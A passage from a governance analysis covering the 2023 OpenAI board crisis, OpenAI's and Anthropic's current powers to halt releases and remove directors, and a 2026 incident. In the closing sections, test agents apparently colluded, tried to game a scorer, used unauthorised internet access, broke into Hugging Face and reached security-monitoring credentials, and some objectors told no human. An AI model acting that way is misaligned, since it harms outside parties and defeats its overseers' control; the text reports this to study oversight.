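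The directors also held brief talks about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed the merger. He was very unhappy about it, while the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended after Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles.

By now Murati was trying to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours from Sunday evening, and she told him she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". The directors publicly stood by their decision that night and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

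The outcome was still uncertain at about 2:30 on Monday morning, when Murati told Altman that things looked "very bad" and he replied that he was willing to walk away if that would help. But by that evening almost the whole staff had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, which meant demanding his own resignation, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

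The directors agreed on Tuesday, 21 November, to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not get his board seat back at first. The new board promised an independent review. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to Altman and Taylor. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. WIRED reports that Nadella's group vetoed at least two of them, though Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

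### How many employees signed

News reports differed on how many of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed the letter demanding that the board resign, mainly because people kept signing throughout Monday. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* has the lowest figure, and Silicon Republic (2023) counted 599. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) gives 738 as of 5:10 p.m. New York time, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 by the end of the day.

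The counts in two later reports do not quite fit this sequence. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported "at least 725" signatures, which was probably Monday's count. Field, writing in 2026, gives more than 750, and a few late signatures would explain the difference. The best figure with a clear time is 747 out of 770, or 97%.

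Signing the letter was a much smaller step than resigning. The employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign". According to The Irish Times, the remaining directors were still prepared on Monday to find out whether they would, but the board gave way before anyone had to. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The letter is therefore strong evidence that staff rejected the dismissal, but it doesn't show that 97% of them would have left.

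### What the participants said under oath

Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. She had also heard that employees were copying his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

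Altman answered at the trial that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Sutskever confirmed what he had written about Altman but criticised how the board had acted. In his deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience, and at the trial he also blamed poor legal advice. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026), he had supported Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and he called that reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

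Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman said opposite things to different people and that the problems continued after his return. She had still wanted him back after his removal, because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process people could trust. These views are compatible, since a person can think a leader manages badly and also think that removing him suddenly would be worse.

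These accounts of Altman agree, but they are not fully independent. Sutskever took most of his evidence from Murati, so on many points the two count as one source. The directors' own dealings with Altman are better evidence, because Toner and McCauley could say first-hand what he had told the board and what he had left out.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine the removal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They also looked at management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and at others that the lawyers found. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

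WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are consistent, since a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive whom it could also lawfully keep. Very little that a chief executive does would oblige a board to remove him, so the second finding exonerates Altman less than it seems to. The published summary does not give WilmerHale's view on whether a sensible board would have dismissed him.

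WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale nevertheless concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. The rushed procedure is hard to reconcile with the directors' claim to have followed a deliberative process.

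According to the summary, the decision came from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Yet four of McCauley's six incidents involved safety. The two accounts are consistent if the directors were objecting to what Altman told them about safety reviews, without believing that any particular product was dangerous. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that safety reviews were involved.

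OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not check how the lawyers had weighed the evidence. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk, testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

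After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Such a hotline might have given the old board a source of information other than Murati.

### Where the chain broke

The removal took legal effect at once. Four of the six directors were enough to approve it, nobody stopped them, and on Sunday Altman entered OpenAI's headquarters with a visitor's badge. The board kept its power after Sutskever changed his mind, because the other three directors still formed a majority of the four who remained. They could have refused to resign. The employees had no vote, but they persuaded the board to use its authority to replace most of its own members.

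The directors' information worried them but was not good enough to convince anyone else, because they had collected it from a few people and checked little of it. They also had no single event to point to. A pattern of small deceptions may be a better reason to dismiss someone than one large mistake, but it takes longer to explain, and people will want to know why the board acted on that particular Friday.

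The directors barely explained the removal. Executives repeatedly asked for specifics, and staff complained in their letter that the directors had never provided written evidence. Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies". He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

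The succession failed because the directors chose Murati as interim chief executive without securing her support. According to Toner, Murati did not want the role unless the board could "legitimize" its decision to remove Altman. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the decision herself by telling her staff that her own complaints had helped to bring it about.

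Toner has a reason to shift the blame, but the text messages support her main point. Mira Murati, the board's chosen successor to Altman, spent her two days in the job working for his return. Shear then took over a company whose staff wanted neither him nor the directors who had appointed him.

### Why the board lost

The most cynical explanation for the revolt is financial self-interest. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the staff, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, although some held far more than others. A sale that would have let employees turn shares into cash was also pending. Investors had stakes to protect too, and some were considering legal action by Monday.

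Money can't explain everything the staff did. Many were angry about being told nothing, which cost them no money. Sutskever, who had about $4 billion at stake, denied worrying about his shares that weekend. His denial can't be tested, and his lawyer would not let him say what the shares were worth. His vote for the dismissal while he owned those shares doesn't prove he was indifferent to money, because he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way and so may not have seen the risk.

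Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer's shares are worth $10 million if everyone stays, lose value in proportion to the number who leave, and are forfeited if she leaves. If another job would pay her $1 million more than OpenAI does, she will go only if she expects more than 90% of her colleagues to go. If Microsoft's offer is worth $4 million more, she will go if she expects more than 60% to go. This is why the signature count mattered. The first 500 signatories were already 65% of the staff, so if she expected them all to leave, she would accept Microsoft's offer but not the other job.

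Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI and keep the team together. But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff meant that the directors could no longer expect them to calm down and stay. Executives and investors were already pressing for Altman's return before Microsoft made the offer, so it did not start the revolt. Other employers were also trying to recruit staff, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match researchers' salaries.

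A third possibility is that the directors were wrong about Altman. The revolt is poor evidence for this, because hardly anyone who signed the letter had seen the case against him. The trial produced some evidence on the other side. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none. That would be true even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's lawyer gave him. Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped the review, while Sutskever admitted he did not know whether it had.

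Based on the evidence now public, the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, and certainly enough to open a formal inquiry. But they had not done the work needed to defend a dismissal to people with billions of dollars at stake. Poor execution is the best explanation for why the removal collapsed so fast, but the money at stake and Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made the directors' mistakes so damaging. An equally clumsy dismissal might well have stood at a company whose staff owned little equity and had nowhere to go together.

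### What might have changed the result

The directors' secrecy before the dismissal was defensible. Altman had already tried to move one independent director off the board and had discussed the departure of another, so Sutskever had reason to fear that Altman would outmanoeuvre them. But the directors also kept their reasons to themselves after the dismissal, when Altman could no longer use his position to block it.

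The directors could have published a short list of incidents on the Friday, such as the undisclosed test in India and the undisclosed ownership of the start-up fund. The board knew of both from its own experience, so publishing them would not have exposed Murati as a source. Employees could then have debated those incidents, not only the board's silence. Giving reasons would probably not have been enough on its own, since Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and both still signed the letter. But they signed when the company already seemed to be falling apart, and an earlier explanation might have kept it from reaching that point.

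A committed successor would probably have made more difference. If Murati had told the staff on Friday that she had raised these concerns herself and would stay to run the company, employees would have had to choose between two leaders they knew. If the directors had asked her beforehand and she had refused, they would have learned that they were not ready. Asking her would also have been less likely to cause a leak than asking a stranger, because she had supplied most of the evidence.

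Prior notice is the weakest of the three remedies. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him before the dismissal. A call an hour beforehand would have spared him a surprise without changing Microsoft's interests, and a week's notice would have given Altman's supporters time to organise. The directors could more safely have told Microsoft after they had signed but before they announced the dismissal, with the reasons and the successor ready.

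The directors could also have suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated, much as South Korea suspends an impeached president. He could then have answered the accusations, and the lawyers could have interviewed the people Sutskever never called. This would have been risky, because WilmerHale later took three months to examine the same events, and Altman could have spent that time campaigning for his return. But staff might have found it harder to threaten resignation over an inquiry than over an unexplained dismissal.

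## Who can remove directors or stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic now

Only one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 kept a seat on OpenAI's board, and the company has since changed its rules. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its October 2025 restructuring and agreed not to object after OpenAI made about 20 commitments. At Anthropic, a separate trust chooses most of the directors.

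### OpenAI's commitments to two states

OpenAI recorded its commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists many of the same terms. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, can remove the company's directors. Shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and advocates that campaigned against the original restructuring plan. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

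Given the shareholdings in October 2025, investors would have struggled to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. The Foundation held 26% of the shares, so its opponents would have needed about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, and Microsoft alone could have blocked the removal. But the Foundation's percentage falls when OpenAI issues new shares to others. If it fell to 15%, opponents would need only about 78% of the other shareholders' votes, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

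When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. It is hard to tell whether directors obey this rule, because it concerns their motives. A director who wants to release a model before a rival does could argue, perhaps sincerely, that humanity benefits when OpenAI leads. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, of the reasons for important safety decisions, which would at least make it harder to invent a justification later.

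The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its power over directors. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the authority of its safety committee. The state can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to study a transaction that requires the 21 days' notice. None of these provisions requires OpenAI to warn the state before releasing a model.

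The board that dismissed Altman had no owners to support it, and the agreements partly make up for that. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Directors who removed a chief executive over safety could now ask two state officials to support them publicly, and an official who agreed could do so quickly. But an official who thought the directors had wrongly allowed a model's release would probably have to go to court, and the model would be in use long before a judge ruled.

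### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Under the memorandum, the company must give it an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds, so it can stop a model because of a danger that nobody had designed a test for. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive about safety.

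It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or internal use. It oversees the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment", but the memorandum mentions only halting releases. The details are in a contract and a board resolution from September 2024, and OpenAI had published neither by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

The coalition also found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, was out of date. OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, so it did not reflect the committee's power to stop a model that meets the thresholds. An employee who relied on it in an emergency might not know about this power, and a drill would find this kind of fault.

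### Two formal requests for a delay

The committee has delayed releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions or requests for data had delayed a model before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

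OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. Both formal requests could predate the 2025 agreements, since the committee already had its powers in 2024. A month's delay while a competitor prepared to launch would be much stronger evidence of the committee's resolve than a three-day delay to finish a test report.

The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because the company may accept the committee's authority or the delays may have mattered too little for anyone to object. Kolter was testifying in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its purpose, so he had a reason to present the committee as effective.

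Still, the committee's members delayed real products that their colleagues wanted to release, and the company waited, which is evidence a drill could not have provided. Frequent small delays also keep the committee practised at using its power, and staff who expect questions have a reason to finish their safety tests early. But the delays Kolter described were requests, and there is no public sign that the committee has ever had to issue an order against the company's wishes.

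The coalition Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. It cited, among other incidents, the July 2026 disclosure that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures that led to the break-in.

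### Nine directors on both boards

The overlap between OpenAI's two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove directors. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026, including Altman. Two more joined in July and one in September. If nobody has left, nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. The other two could not remove anyone by themselves, and would need four votes from the nine if removal takes a majority of all the Foundation's directors.

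OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. This has some merit, because directors on both boards should be much better informed than the 2023 board was. But they are unlikely to overrule, as Foundation directors, a risky plan they have approved as company directors. They must attend annual training on their separate duties, which may help them notice this conflict but cannot remove it.

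Directors' outside interests are a bigger problem than their ties to management, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. The company's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests are a conflict. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The Foundation also has a financial interest, since it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

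The agreements also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021. He joined the safety committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's requirement for two Foundation-only directors. California's wording refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. But a new expert is probably better than an existing director who gives up their company seat, so it would be odd for California to object.

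Christiano brings technical judgement to a committee whose members all work part time. He also works at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His appointment does not solve the staffing problem, because when the coalition wrote in September 2026, there was no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

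A committee that relies on the company's safety staff for every analysis will find it hard to tell when those staff are wrong. The Foundation could fix this itself, because the company must provide, without charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the structure the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry today". OpenAI could support that claim in its annual report on progress towards its mission, but it had not published one by early September 2026. The first was due by about the end of October. The coalition wanted the report to cover when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and whether its rights would survive a sale of shares to the public.

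### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove directors but cannot directly stop a release. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trust at first chose one of five directors, and was to choose three as time passed or the company raised money. It now elects four of seven, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). If someone could withhold that approval indefinitely, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats.

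The trust does this through Class T stock, a class with a single share and no right to profits. The trustees are not directors, so they do not have to vote on their own removal.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees need less AI safety expertise to choose directors than they would to judge whether a model is safe, but they still have to recognise when their directors have made a bad safety decision.

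Anthropic's trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A member of management therefore learns in advance who will join the body that oversees the board. The notice gives her time to lobby, though not the power to veto the appointment.

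*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the company's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect to order a halt. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them, elect others and ask again. Finding new directors could take weeks, whereas OpenAI's committee could stop an OpenAI release directly.

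Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, which OpenAI's directors have to set aside in safety decisions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The trust has not always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. For at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. The empty seat had much the same effect as a vote for the person in office, as in South Korea's Constitutional Court.

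### Whether shareholders can overrule the trust

The trustees appoint new trustees themselves, so outsiders need some way to correct them if they go wrong. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* defends a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argues that the trust is an experiment and may need changes its designers did not foresee. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power over the board, because by then the stakes are higher and the company has had more time to find mistakes.

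The most damaging criticism is that the trust is powerless, because the trustees may never dare to act if shareholders can rewrite the trust whenever it acts against their interests. For several years outsiders could not judge how serious this problem was. loops explains that the charter contained no override, so the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished then, might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

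Mowshowitz read the October 2026 registration statement and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain matters. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. If an override needed a hypothetical 75% of the general vote, the founders would need about half of the votes held by everyone else. If it needed 85%, they would need about 70% of those votes. The other holders could not reach either threshold without the founders.

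The failsafe therefore protects the founders better than outside investors, and the founders are the people the trust might most need to restrain. It also gives employees a role. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 without a vote, and if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could join the founders in formally overruling the trustees.

The trust still has some power. If its directors dismissed a chief executive, the dismissal would take effect at once, while an override would take time to organise. The founders would also have to agree among themselves, and a dispute over a dangerous model might well divide them. According to Lichtenberg, if most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among the public shares. Overruling a trust that exists to protect the public would also embarrass a safety-focused company in front of its customers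 and regulators.

The trust will matter more if the founders leave. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Anthropic would then have a staggered board, with directors serving three-year terms. Investors would gain influence over board elections but would still find it hard to remove directors quickly.

On the available evidence, the trust is a strong check on outside investors and on any future chief executive who isn't a founder. It can delay the present founders and force a public argument with them, which could be enough to stop one reckless release, but it would probably not win a long fight.

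### What embedded evaluators add

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, according to the company's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements made that month with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

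None of these evaluators can stop training or a release. The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates their power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders. An evaluator who finds a danger has to convince OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's board or the public. But if an evaluator warns the directors in writing and they release the model anyway, they can't later say that they weren't told.

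Four evaluators are likely to find more than one would, but managers could keep the same sensitive project from all of them. METR also works at both companies, so a weakness in its methods could cause it to miss the same danger at each.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may justify withholding the evidence from the public, but not from the trustees or directors who might need to act on it. They should receive the full version early enough to use it before a release.

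### The two designs, link by link

| Link | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The safety committee's chair sees the company board's papers; four groups of embedded evaluators | The trust gets advance notice of certain major actions; METR staff work inside the company |
| Trigger | The committee's judgement, even if a model meets the risk thresholds | The directors' judgement, or the trustees' loss of confidence in the directors |
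| Decision to halt a release | Safety committee | Company's board |
| Decision to remove directors | Foundation's board, most of whose members are also company directors | Trustees, for the directors they elect |
| Replacing directors | Foundation chooses all of them | Trust chooses four of seven |
| Who might overturn a decision | Foundation's board | Founders and employees, by changing the trust |

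OpenAI has the better power to halt releases, because its committee can act on a single model without removing anybody, has a duty to ignore profits and has apparently delayed releases without a crisis. Anthropic's trust has the better power to remove directors, because its members are separate from the directors and own no shares in the company. In a company that combined the two, a committee could stop a release and an independent body could replace directors who ignored the committee.

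At both companies, the people who hold these powers may not be told about a problem. Anthropic's trust gets advance notice of events such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but a leader could make many dangerous decisions without transferring anything. At OpenAI, Kolter receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive, which helps only if managers tell the directors about a problem.

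Both bodies depend on employees to carry out their decisions. OpenAI's committee needs engineers to hold back the model, and Anthropic's board needs someone to run the company if it dismisses the chief executive. The rules determine who fills an empty board seat, but the board must still find a chief executive whom the staff will follow, as OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. A halted release similarly needs a plan for what evidence would allow it to go ahead. OpenAI has not disclosed what its committee asked for the two times it formally requested a delay.

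The hardest part of a removal is still getting others to accept it. Anthropic's main business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but some supply its chips and computing capacity under contracts that let them withhold financing if the company misses certain conditions. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used those rights to pressure Anthropic. But a partner can undermine a board without a vote, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff.

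## When a developer halts its own work: OpenAI's 2026 incident and training pause

The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested came at the end of a model's development. A halt during training or testing depends on other people, mainly the engineers and security staff who run the work. In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Staff had seen signs of trouble for about eight weeks before they stopped the tests.

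The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. They worked as agents, each carrying out a long task by itself using software tools. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to cheat, and METR thinks their main goal was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

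### Eight weeks of warnings

The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others, and agents were using the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security alert led back to ExploitGym | Advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and an investigation found that agents had taken control of it | Repaired the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
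| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The most harmful missed halt was perhaps the one in May. The research model that later drove the attack was in training while agents could communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour, which made it more likely to recur. Stopping the training early might have kept the model from learning it.

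OpenAI has not explained the advice of 27 June. One likely reason for the advice is that ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so an alert about an attack could look like a normal part of the test.

The crash in July interrupted the tests only briefly. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Staff had closed the security gaps they knew about without finding out why the agents were using them, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. The New York Stock Exchange made a similar mistake in January 2023, when staff blamed a failed check on unfinished maintenance and did not investigate further.

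The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't learn that its models were responsible until a week later, after an alert on 19 July about agents breaking into its own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out. By then the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A late halt therefore carries an extra risk with AI, because the models may gain access to the developer's security monitoring before anyone stops them.

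Some work also continued after OpenAI ordered the halt. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still in use. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and stop tests across the whole company.

### Why nobody stopped the tests

One team saw the messages in May, and the security staff on call in June also knew that agents were communicating. But the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the message exchange or understand its importance.

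Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 test in 100 is dangerous and that each of three independent warnings is five times as likely in a dangerous test as in a normal one. A team that knows of only one warning should put the chance of danger at about 5%, while a team that knows of all three should put it at about 56%.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which are automated systems that check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Some agents wrote that the attack was wrong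 and declined to join it, but none of them alerted a human, according to US congressman Greg Casar's letter to Sam Altman (2026).

It was also unclear who could order a halt. OpenAI plans clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This implies that its existing rules on these points were not clear enough.

OpenAI did not state in its reports whether the cost of interrupting the test influenced anyone in June, but that cost was probably small next to the harm. Suppose a day's halt would have cost $100,000 in idle computers and staff time. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites expert estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. Under the rule p > F ÷ (F + M), with F as $100,000 and only the lower estimate, $4 million, counted as the harm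 M, a halt was justified if the chance of danger was above about 2.4%. The invented team with one warning and a 5% estimate of danger already had enough reason to stop.

But a person on call experiences these consequences differently, because colleagues complain the next morning if they stop a test for nothing, while the harm from a missed halt may fall on another company weeks later.

Most of this explanation comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators, two from its own staff and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at the company, but their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs. No independent body has published a review of the decisions not to stop. Casar also complained that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests.

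### Stop-work authority

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord or presses a button, and a team leader comes to help. If they fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line keeps moving; otherwise, it stops. Most pulls disrupt production very little, so workers can use the cord often and managers get used to responding.

Managers' reactions matter as much as the equipment. At General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, workers had learned to keep the line moving whatever went wrong. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant as a joint venture. It used Toyota's methods and employed largely the same people. Managers encouraged workers to pull the cord, and quality improved sharply.

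Oil companies and builders use a similar rule called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe without asking a manager. Having this authority does not ensure that workers will use it. Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, but nobody halted the work after a pressure test gave worrying results. The rig exploded that night, killing 11 people.

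OpenAI's new procedure is closer to Toyota's cord than its old one was. When a monitor raises its most serious kind of alert, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call needed a reason to stop. Making a pause the default is the best change OpenAI made, because people who are unsure will usually follow the default.

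The rule still depends on someone answering the page and being willing to act. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. The rule also covers only the most serious alerts, so it may give staff little practice. Short pauses for moderate alerts, such as an agent using the internet without permission, would give them more practice.

OpenAI could publish how often staff pause work under this rule and how many of the alerts are false. A record of regular short pauses would be better evidence that the power works than one long, famous pause.

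### What stopped in August, and what continued

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

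OpenAI disclosed the wider pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

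| Work | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools | From just after the incident, with projects returning one at a time |
| The research model behind the attack and its derivatives | From 25 July at the latest |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, on undisclosed dates |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
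| Astra projects that fell short of new security rules | From about 7 August until each project met the rules |
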